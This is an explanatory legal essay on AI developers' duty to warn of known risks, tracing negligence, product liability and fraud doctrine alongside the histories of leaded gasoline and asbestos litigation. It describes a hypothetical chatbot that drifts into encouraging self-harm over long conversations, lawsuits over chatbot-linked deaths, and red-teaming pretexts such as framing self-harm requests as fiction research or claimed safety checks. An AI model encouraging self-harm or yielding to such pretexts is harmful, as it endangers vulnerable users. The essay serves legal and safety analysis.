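# The legal duty of AI developers to warn of risks they know about

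## What a duty to warn is, and how AI developers learn of risks

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell someone about a danger so that they can avoid it. In the United States it comes mostly from tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, and each state has its own version. In a failure-to-warn lawsuit, the plaintiff argues that the lack of an adequate warning about a product's risks caused an injury. Manufacturers of drugs, chemicals and machines have faced such lawsuits for decades. AI developers now face them too, and are also subject to newer statutes on reporting and older law on fraud.

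Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. Its testers find that the model behaves well when a user asks directly about self-harm, but that in rare cases, over conversations of hundreds of messages, it gradually starts encouraging a distressed user to self-harm. Nobody knows exactly what triggers this. The company could delay the release, retrain the model, add a filter that ends such conversations, or release the chatbot with a warning. It also has to decide whom to tell, starting with users. Deployers, the businesses that build products on another company's model, may be about to offer the chatbot to schoolchildren or patients. Bystanders might get hurt if the same fault leads the model to encourage violence against others. Regulators may also want to know, as may investors, whose shares could fall if lawsuits follow.

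What an AI developer must disclose depends on who is at risk and which law applies. Tort law covers physical injury to users and to many other people. A duty to report to a regulator usually requires a statute. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain incidents. Securities law protects investors. The duty to bystanders is less settled. Most states recognize some duty on therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, and a writer in Lawfare asks whether AI companies should have a similar one.

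### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2001) found that every state used this four-part account, with perhaps two exceptions.

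Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that defendants seldom contest it, because modern courts recognize a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The duty does not depend on a contract. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. It therefore protects a person who uses a chatbot for free, and may also protect people who don't use it. The duty is much narrower where the plaintiff has lost only money or suffered only distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly released model that talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe emotional harm. The child would probably have no claim under present negligence doctrine, and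 Ramakrishnan urges the courts to change that.

Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care, which is ordinarily a question for a jury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was of a foreseeable kind. A developer whose own testers saw the chatbot encourage self-harm would struggle to argue that self-harm was unforeseeable. The but-for part is harder for plaintiffs in warning cases because they have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, though some courts presume that people heed adequate warnings. Damage means an actual injury. If the faulty chatbot harms nobody, there is no negligence claim, even if the company was reckless to release it.

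Most of the argument in a case like this would be about breach. The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the common law, lists the main factors, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions against it are. Lawyers often reduce these to a formula associated with the federal judge Learned Hand, under which care is lacking when the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm times its size:

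B < P × L

Here B is the burden, P the probability and L the loss. The formula allows some risk-taking. The policy group Fathom contrasts driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, with speeding at night on a winding residential road. A notice on the chatbot's opening screen would be a very small burden, so even a small probability of suicide would justify it. The notice might still be insufficient, because someone in despair, several hundred messages into a conversation, may not remember a line of text from the first day. A jury could decide that reasonable care also required the filter or the delay.

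### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a seller is liable for harm from a defective product even without proof that the seller was careless. The jury therefore focuses on the chatbot itself rather than the company's conduct. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design, or warnings. Under one California jury instruction on design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof helps a plaintiff who has no access to the company's records.

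The advantage is smaller for warnings, because courts judge a defective warning by a test quite close to negligence. Choi makes the same point about most of modern product liability, where courts have gradually returned to ideas of reasonableness. Negligence could cover a model that a company used only internally or that was stolen from it, whereas product liability would not, because it applies only to products sold or otherwise distributed commercially.

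Whether a chatbot counts as a product is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical object. A federal trial court in Florida has since treated a chatbot as a product, in an early ruling in the Character.AI litigation. Plaintiffs plead both strict liability and negligence. In a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user named Shamblin, they allege a separate failure to warn under each theory, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

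### How a developer finds out

A developer usually first learns of a risk from a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause harm. For the chatbot, testers might write several hundred conversations for a simulated user in distress, run each one many times and measure how often the replies encourage injury. The developer can try to lower that rate by further training and then measure it again. A model's safety training can weaken over a long exchange, so an evaluation made up of single questions could miss this fault. Ramakrishnan notes that most of the evaluation work companies have published concerns catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that developers have only more recently committed to substantial testing for child safety and mental health.

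Red-teaming is less orderly and involves deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might present a request for self-harm methods as research for a novel, or claim to be running an authorized safety check. One success proves that the behavior is possible but is little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it. Some developers also bring in outside testers, such as academics, specialist firms or government institutes. Their reports can matter in court because the developer is no longer the only party that has the finding.

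Developers learn much of what they know about a model's risks after release, partly because users discover behavior that testers didn't look for. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor conversations, flag dangerous ones and suspend accounts, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot monitor the copies that other people run. Fortune (2026) reported on a suit over the death of a man named Gavalas, who used Google's Gemini chatbot. The plaintiffs claim that Google had flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. Developers also learn of risks from user complaints, such as a parent's email with screenshots, and from staff warnings, such as an engineer's memo asking for a later launch date. Such information can raise the question of a post-sale duty to warn, which is a duty to warn about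 a danger learned of after the product's release.

Some of the findings end up in a model card or system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. A card can be evidence of what the company knew on the date of publication. It can also support a defense. In response to one lawsuit over a suicide, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as evidence that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. A card is probably less effective as a warning, because few teenagers will read a long technical document, though an engineer at a deployer might read one before building on the model.

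### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a company knew, and plaintiffs usually prove it with the company's own documents and witnesses. The testers' report on the long conversations is evidence of actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a reasonable expert in its place would have known it. The Shamblin plaintiffs allege both kinds when they claim that OpenAI failed to warn of "known or knowable" dangers of psychological dependency.

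The second kind matters most when a company has not looked for a risk. Suppose the testers had tried only single messages and found nothing wrong. If competent developers routinely test long conversations, a court could treat the company as if it knew what such a test would have revealed. Choi describes an objective standard that is the same for an unpaid hobbyist as for a paid expert and does not excuse ignorance of a commonly used technique. Even following industry practice may not be enough if the whole industry is too lax. But reasonable care does not require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that has yet to become established practice. Because AI changes so fast, lawyers will have plenty of room to dispute when a testing method became established.

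Constructive knowledge can be enough for negligence, but actual knowledge exposes a company to more liability. Proof that the company consciously disregarded a serious risk can bring punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, and common-law fraud generally depends on what the defendant knew or believed.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

Four versions of the chatbot's release show how the legal position changes with what the company says. In the first, the company states in its model card that the chatbot never encourages self-harm. This is a misrepresentation, because testers have seen it do so. In the second, the company reports in the card that the chatbot gave a safe answer in 99 percent of self-harm tests, but omits that every test was a single message. The figure is accurate but misleading, which makes it a half-truth. In the third, the company publishes nothing about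 self-harm. In the fourth, it discusses the problem in the card but puts no adequate warning where users will see it. Users who were physically harmed could sue for failure to warn in any of the four versions, but a fraud claim would be hardest to make in the third.

Contract and tort law start from the position that nobody has to volunteer information without some particular reason to do so, according to *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025). *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942) illustrates this traditional rule. A man alleged that a bank had sold him a house that it knew termites were destroying, and that he could not readily have found them on inspection. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against him. In the opinion, available on Justia, the judges acknowledged that the complaint had some moral appeal but declined to hold sellers to "a standard so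 idealistic". They also worried about where liability would stop, because they saw no way to write a special rule for termites or to make the outcome depend on how likely each possible defect was to exist and to be discovered. Much the same reluctance lies behind the rule that a passerby has no duty to rescue a stranger.

The termite rule is not a reliable defense for the chatbot company, though. Swinton complained of a bad bargain, whereas a company that releases a physically dangerous system has helped create the danger. Its silence can therefore breach the ordinary duty of care, and an injured user need not prove that it intended to deceive.

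Silence can also amount to fraudulent concealment, which means intentionally hiding a material fact that one has a duty to disclose, or telling a misleading half-truth, so that others rely on it to their harm. According to the notes to California's model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment*, nondisclosure outside relationships of special trust is actionable in three situations: the defendant said something that the missing facts would materially qualify, actively hid the facts, or alone had access to them and knew that the plaintiff could not reasonably discover them. The third situation fits unpublished test results fairly well. But all three require some relationship between the parties from which a duty to disclose can arise, which a paying subscriber has with the developer and a bystander ordinarily does not.

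Consumer protection statutes can cover deception that fraud law does not. In *Peter Agnitti vs. Philip Morris USA Inc. & others* (2026), a suit over a smoker's death from lung cancer, the Massachusetts Appeals Court compared the two. To prove fraud, the plaintiff must show that the defendant made a statement of material fact it knew was false and meant the plaintiff to act on it, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it. To prove deception under the state's consumer statute, the plaintiff doesn't have to show reliance or that the defendant knew the statement was false, only that the deception foreseeably caused the loss. Even a literally true statement can violate the statute if omissions make the overall impression misleading. The trial judge had told jurors that they could find a violation only if they also found the company liable for a tort such as fraud or negligence. The appeals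 court held that this was an error and ordered a new trial on the consumer claim. In Massachusetts, the 99 percent figure could therefore be grounds for a claim even if the person who wrote the card believed it was fair.

Investors are in a weaker position when a company says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company's subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and the company's public offering documents did not discuss an upcoming international cap on the sulfur content of shipping fuel. When the company later announced a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell 41 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" cannot support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud, even if another regulation required the disclosure. The investor must identify a statement that the omission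 made misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and a separate statute creates liability for omitting required facts from a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

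## Leaded gasoline, 1921–1996: a known poison and no duty to warn buyers

A century ago, few of the laws described above applied to an American company that sold the public a dangerous chemical. The makers of leaded gasoline knew that lead was poisonous, but nobody had measured how small amounts of it in car exhaust would affect people over many years. No federal law required the companies to find out or to warn buyers. An AI developer is in a similar position when its testers have found a hazard but cannot say how many users it will hurt.

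On December 9, 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, ran a test engine on gasoline containing tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound. The engine became quieter and more powerful, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021). Car engines of the time wasted most of their fuel. Compressing the gasoline and air more before ignition would have reduced the waste, but it made the mixture burn too fast, causing a knock that could damage the engine. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. General Motors contracted with DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey to manufacture it, and leaded gasoline went on sale on February 1, 1923. The companies called it "Ethyl", without mentioning lead, and in 1924 a new company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, took over the marketing.

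Scientists warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the U.S. Public Health Service that early production had already caused several serious cases of lead poisoning, and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through letters in the National Archives. A division head at the Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, who led the Service, asked DuPont's chairman about the effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, one of the General Motors researchers who had discovered the additive's use, replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street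 to contain too little lead to detect.

The Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, was to provide the data through a study that General Motors paid for. The company asked the bureau not to issue the usual progress reports to the press. In June 1924 it obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl company asked for and received the right to approve them, which let it veto the publication of a government safety study of its own product. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in internal letters because they feared leaks to newspapers. Meanwhile, General Motors told the American Medical Association that the unfinished study would show no danger from even prolonged exposure to exhaust.

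### The poisoned workers

Five of the 49 men who worked in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died between October 26 and 30, 1924. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The father of one of the dead told reporters that the plant's doctors had assured his son the work wouldn't hurt him. The county prosecutor concluded that many of the men had not known the danger, and the state's labor commissioner said nobody had told him about it either. Midgley blamed the workers, who he said had ignored warnings at another plant.

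Workers had been poisoned at other plants before Bayway. The Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labor group, counted at least two deaths in Dayton and four at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, since September 1923. The New York Times later reported eight deaths and more than 300 poisonings at Deepwater in two years. Workers called that plant "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. Adding the deaths at Bayway and Dayton to the Times figure gives a total of 15. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the total at 17 or more.

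The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and newspapers reported that the public was in no danger. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel anyway. The deaths proved that the concentrated additive was extremely dangerous, but they were much weaker evidence about gasoline that contained a small amount of it, or about the exhaust.

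### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl company suspended sales on May 5, 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline. On May 20 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought industry, labor and public health experts together in Washington. Cumming told them in his opening remarks, published in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), that no federal law gave the Service jurisdiction over interstate shipments of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The Service could investigate and inform the public, but restrictions were up to states and cities. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food, and asked for legislation to close the gap.

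Charles Kettering, the Ethyl company's president, argued that cars were getting only about 5 percent of the energy out of their gasoline and that the additive would allow engines that used less fuel. Frank Howard, also speaking for the company, called the discovery an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who had been testing the additive for the industry, said he was making no plea for industrial progress. He promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, but he did not think opinions were a good enough reason to discard such a useful material.

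Henderson tried to answer with numbers. He estimated that exhaust contained 1.4 milligrams of lead for each liter of carbon monoxide, and the air in New York's streets contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000. A man who breathed 4,000 liters of that air in ten hours would therefore inhale:

4,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × 1.4 ≈ 0.56 milligrams of lead

Henderson rounded this to half a milligram, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. The calculation assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, which Henderson acknowledged was an overestimate. But it left out the lead that painters, printers and many others already carried in their bodies.

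Henderson also complained that the companies had not warned the people who handled the product. In the early months, dealers poured the concentrated additive into customers' tanks from one-ounce bottles. One man wrote to Henderson from West Virginia that he had helped fill thousands of these bottles and had repeatedly got the fluid on his arms up to the elbows "before we knew there was any danger". Henderson said the developers bore a "really terrible responsibility" for this. By then, according to Kehoe, the Ethyl company had recalled the concentrated fluid from garages and filling stations, which protected their workers better than a label would have.

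Recalls and labels could do little about the exhaust. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, told the conference that a company might control conditions in a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" A warning could prompt a mechanic to wear gloves, but it could not help a child playing beside a busy road avoid the air. The only effective ways to protect that child were to sell less leaded gasoline or to take the lead out.

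### The 1926 study and Kehoe's rule

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee, which had about seven months to produce an answer. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. They compared 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. The other 61 men worked in two industrial plants with heavy exposure to lead dust. The study included no children and no residents of busy streets.

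In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled it. They left the Surgeon General to write the regulations and the states to enforce them, and included suggestions in an appendix. They conceded that they had studied few people for a short time. They warned that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead they had observed could lead to poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people, and they urged Congress to pay for further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many of the committee members privately thought the study "half baked".

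Sales resumed, and the government did not carry out the further research. Kehoe did it instead, funded by the industry, and reported in 1928 that he had found no evidence of a public hazard. From 1930 to 1965 he worked at the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory, where he remained the most influential medical defender of leaded gasoline. Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* describes the scientists the industry funded as guardians of the criteria for judging lead's effects.

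Kehoe's position at the conference, that a product may stay on the market until its critics prove it causes harm, became known as the Kehoe rule. Henderson wanted no general use of such a substance until somebody had proved it harmless. Most of the public health officials at the conference were closer to Kehoe, because they worried about oil supplies and thought it unfair to ban a useful fuel on suspicion. Read strictly, Henderson's rule would also keep almost everything off the market, since nobody can prove that a product carries no risk. But Kehoe's rule works only if someone without a stake in the answer has the money and access to look for harm, and hardly anyone did for about four decades after the 1926 report.

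Kehoe also influenced what doctors considered normal. At the conference he reported finding lead in the excreta of ten men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded gasoline. If everyone carries some lead, finding it in a garage worker looks less alarming. Joseph Aub of Harvard objected that his laboratory had found none in the excreta of normal people, and none in the bones of 19 of 26 amputation patients.

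Clair Patterson revived this dispute in 1965. He was a geochemist who measured lead isotopes to study how the Earth formed, and he had no connection with the industry's medical research. He argued that Americans commonly had far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and that it came from pollution. A company history, *Ethyl Corporation*, credits him with showing that city dwellers had 50 percent more lead in their blood than people in rural areas. The comparison undermined the assumption that common lead levels were safe, but it did not prove that anyone was ill, or that gasoline was responsible, since cities also had other sources of lead.

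### Regulation before proof of harm

In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency proposed limits on lead in 1972. Its staff struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the limits, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. When the EPA revised the proposal in 1973, Ethyl emphasized that the agency's own administrator had admitted there was a serious controversy among government medical experts. The final rules, issued that November, required refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

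Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the EPA's rules aside, but the full court reversed the panel by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the EPA had to show that lead in gasoline was dangerous "in and of itself", apart from lead in food and paint. The majority rejected both arguments, reasoning that a town in a hurricane's path is in danger even if the storm misses it. It accepted the agency's reading of "will endanger" as a "significant risk of harm", and held that a small chance of a great harm could qualify as well as a large chance of a smaller one. This test is close to the P × L (probability times loss) in the negligence formula.

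On the second point, the majority gave the example of a person whose food accounts for 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and the air for another 30. Either amount might be harmless alone, but the combined 60 is a definite threat to health. If the EPA had to consider each source separately, it could almost never regulate any of them. The court still required a rational basis in the evidence and ruled out "hunches or wild guesses". It was deciding what a regulator may do under one statute. It did not hold that the companies had owed anyone a warning, and it did not award anyone compensation.

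About 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead at the time of the decision. The decline sped up as more new cars came with catalytic converters, which required unleaded fuel, and the United States completed its ban on leaded gasoline for ordinary road vehicles in 1996. A 2022 systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, lists loss of IQ and attention problems among the main effects on children, and heart disease, stroke and kidney disease among those on adults. The worldwide phase-out has meant 1.2 million fewer premature deaths and brings $2.4 trillion in annual benefits, according to an estimate publicized by the United Nations Environment Programme.

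### What the companies hid

People often describe this history as a concealment, and the companies did hide several things. They obtained a veto over the Bureau of Mines study and kept its progress out of the press. A newspaper editor near Deepwater told The New York Times that DuPont suppressed news about the lead plant. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official seen as independent, was a consultant to the Ethyl company when he wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* vouching for the fuel's safety. Nine days before the conference, Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University researcher who studied the additive for the company, wrote to someone at the Bureau of Mines that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked the recipient to keep this confidential.

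The basic danger was public, though. New York's major newspapers covered the Bayway deaths for days. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The government printed the conference transcript and the committee's doubts about its own study. Henderson also publicly disputed the industry's claim that there was no alternative to lead, which Kovarik calls false. He told the conference that Yale chemists knew of other substances that could stop knock.

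The experts also disagreed in good faith about the central question of what low doses from exhaust would do over decades. Nobody had measured those effects, so the companies cannot have concealed the results. They had something closer to constructive knowledge, because they knew that lead accumulates in the body and started selling the product without doing the tests. *Ten myths* says that company archives may still hold thousands of unreleased pages, so historians may yet find more.

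The label therefore fits the workers' case better than the motorists'. A worker whose employer's doctor said the work was safe got a false assurance about a danger the company was much better placed to know about. A 1927 magazine advertisement for Ethyl didn't mention lead, which was more like a half-truth, and a driver who saw it could have learned of the controversy from a newspaper.

### Why injury law did so little

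Even the workers had limited remedies. By the 1920s most states had workers' compensation, which pays an injured employee fixed benefits without proof of fault and, in exchange, generally bars a negligence suit against the employer. The payments did not depend on whether the company had hidden the danger. Drivers and garage owners faced the rule of privity, which often prevented buyers from suing a manufacturer they had not dealt with directly. Courts were only beginning to abandon that rule.

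Privity mattered less as the decades passed, but causation remained a severe problem. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell whether it came from gasoline, paint or food. If the person with 60 micrograms in the D.C. Circuit's example were a child who did badly at school, the parents would have to prove that the child would have done better without the lead from gasoline, and then connect that lead to a particular company. The EPA, by contrast, needed to show only a significant risk to city children as a group. Most victims had no reason to suspect an injury, because a child who has lost a few IQ points has no symptom that a doctor would trace to gasoline.

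In September 1999, seven children from four Baltimore families sued 21 companies and trade groups over lead in paint and in dust from exhaust. Maryland's highest court recounted the history of the case in *Kennedy v. Lasting Paints, Inc.* (2008). The children alleged both negligent and strict-liability failure to warn, among other claims. In February 2002 the trial court dismissed those counts against Ethyl, DuPont and PPG, the three companies sued over tetraethyl lead, and the fraud counts against every defendant. No jury had heard evidence of what the companies knew in the 1920s. The children appealed and were still litigating in 2008. According to Ethyl's *Form 10-K* for 2002, a second Baltimore lead suit against the company was completely dismissed, and the plaintiffs did not appeal.

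## How courts made manufacturers warn, 1916–1998

The privity rule, which kept many drivers from suing the makers of leaded gasoline, came from an 1842 English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright*. A man hurt when a mail coach broke down sued the contractor who had supplied it, and lost. Courts made exceptions for a few products, such as poisons and explosives, whose normal function is to injure or destroy.

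American courts began to drop the rule after the New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. One wheel contained defective wood, and its spokes crumbled while he was in the car, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable company that had supplied it with 80,000 others, none of which had proved defective. Nobody claimed that Buick knew of the defect and hid it. But Buick had not inspected the wheel, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect.

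Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. The court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care, even without a contract with the user, if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it. The danger had to be "not merely possible, but probable". Buick had to carry out simple tests on the wheel even though it came from a good supplier, and the more probable the danger, the more care Buick had to take. The court left open whether the wheel's maker could also be liable.

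In a textbook quoted in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), Dan Dobbs and two co-authors credit Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". The decision bound only New York's courts, and other states took decades to follow. It concerned careless construction rather than warnings, but once a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the people who used its product, those users could argue that the duty included warning them of its dangers.

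### The Restatement rules of 1965

The American Law Institute set out two versions of that argument in the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 388, a negligence rule, covers anyone who supplies a product for others to use, even without selling it. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the product is likely to be dangerous in use, has no reason to believe that users will realize this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them.

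Section 402A, the strict liability rule, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the user. A perfectly made product can meet this test if it lacks a warning. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court listed earlier examples from the state, including a dynamite fuse sold with no statement of its burning time and a golf cart that tended to tip over when turning.

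An official comment on section 402A limits the duty to warn to dangers that the seller knew about or should have discovered by "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". Strict liability was supposed to apply even to careful sellers, so courts argued for the next quarter of a century about how much a seller's knowledge should matter in warning cases.

### Borel and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. He testified that at the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but the men on his jobs told each other that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". His employers did not supply respirators in the early years, and he found the later ones impossible to breathe through, so he sometimes tied a wet handkerchief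 over his nose. In 1970 doctors removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before his lawsuit went to trial, and his widow took it over.

Borel's workers' compensation settlement did not prevent him from suing the companies that made the insulation. Six of them were still defendants when the case reached the jury. On appeal to the Fifth Circuit, in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), they argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But a British doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and American doctors had reported cases among insulation workers by 1934. The U.S. Public Health Service documented the risk in asbestos textile factories in 1938. An expert witness for the companies agreed that it was common knowledge in the 1930s that inhaling asbestos caused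 asbestosis.

The companies' best evidence was a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "a relatively safe operation". But 95 percent of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer to show. The 1926 study of leaded gasoline had much the same weakness. In 1965 the physician Irving Selikoff and colleagues published X-ray results for 1,117 insulation workers. They found abnormalities in 10 percent of the men who had started within the previous ten years and in 94 percent of those who had started at least 40 years earlier.

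The jury found four of the six companies negligent, but none grossly negligent. It also found Borel careless, which under Texas law at the time defeated his negligence claim, but he won against all six companies on strict liability. The damages came to $79,436.24. Companies that settled before trial had already paid about a quarter of that.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. At a minimum, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product, and the law presumes that it knows what they reveal. It must also test the product, with research in proportion to the danger, and cannot wait for others to raise the alarm. None of the six companies had tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it, or checked whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit recommended in industry guidelines.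 The jury could therefore find that the companies had at least constructive knowledge of the danger.

The companies also argued that insulation was useful enough to justify its risks. The court accepted that its usefulness might justify selling it, but not selling it without a warning, because a worker "has a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk".

Causation looked difficult to prove, because Borel had used many products over 33 years and nobody could tell which dust had made him ill. The court reasoned that asbestosis is cumulative, so the jury could find that each company's product had done some of the damage. Because nobody could divide the injury, each company was liable for all of it unless it could prove its own share. Borel had an easier task than the families who sued over leaded gasoline, because nobody disputed that asbestos had caused his asbestosis or that he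 had often used all six companies' products.

The companies asked for a rehearing, and three of them pointed out that they had put labels on their packages in 1964 and 1966. The judges refused in a second opinion, which also eased the doubts of a colleague, Judge Gee, according to *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.*, Tulane Law School's catalog entry for the case papers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1974.

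Borel's widow won mainly with published studies. In 1977, lawyers in other asbestos cases obtained letters from the 1930s belonging to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another asbestos manufacturer. In 1935 Simpson wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, one of the companies Borel had sued, that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be. The lawyer agreed that publicity about asbestosis should be kept to a minimum. The letters were evidence that the two companies actually knew of the danger and wanted to keep it quiet, which helped later plaintiffs ask for punitive damages. They were much weaker evidence against manufacturers that had not taken part in the correspondence.

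### Risks that nobody could have known about

Borel's case left open whether manufacturers are liable for failing to warn of a danger that really is undiscoverable. The New Jersey Supreme Court took up that question in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), which combined six asbestos suits. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s, doctors had believed that only textile mill workers, who breathed far more dust, were at risk. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and ruled unanimously that it was no defense. It reasoned that strict liability concerned the safety of the product, and the insulation had been unsafe whether or not anyone could have known it.

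The judges gave three practical reasons. Manufacturers can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices, so the people who profit from a product pay for its harm. Liability also encourages manufacturers to do research, because what science can discover at a given time depends partly on how much industry has spent on research. A trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse the jury.

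The argument about research is a good reply to a company that did little testing and then claims ignorance, although the duty to test already covers that company if adequate tests would have found the danger. The New Jersey judges anticipated this point and objected that a jury would have to guess what adequate spending on research in earlier years would have revealed. Their point about insurance is weaker. John Wade, a law professor quoted in *Anderson*, asked how an insurer could calculate a premium for a hazard that nobody knows exists.

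In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its position of two years earlier. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth turned gray. From 1956 onward, researchers had published findings suggesting that this family of drugs accumulated in growing bones and teeth. The manufacturer proposed a warning for all its drugs of this type in November 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one for the others but saw almost no clinical evidence against Declomycin. Eight doctors complained to the company in 1963, and that December it added the warning to Declomycin too.

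The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it distributed the product. The judges wrote that a warning about a possible unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". They did not formally overrule *Beshada*, but they declined to read it as a general rule. They also required the manufacturer to prove what information had been unavailable, since it was better placed than the patient to know. If a substantial number of doctors or consumers complain about a side effect, the manufacturer must warn of it, even before anyone has proved that the drug is the cause. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that receives many similar complaints from users.

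California reached a similar result in *Anderson*. Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, had worked near men installing and removing asbestos insulation. The California Supreme Court let the manufacturers present evidence to the jury that the risk had been unknowable. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the majority asked. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that business groups which had joined the case welcomed the decision.

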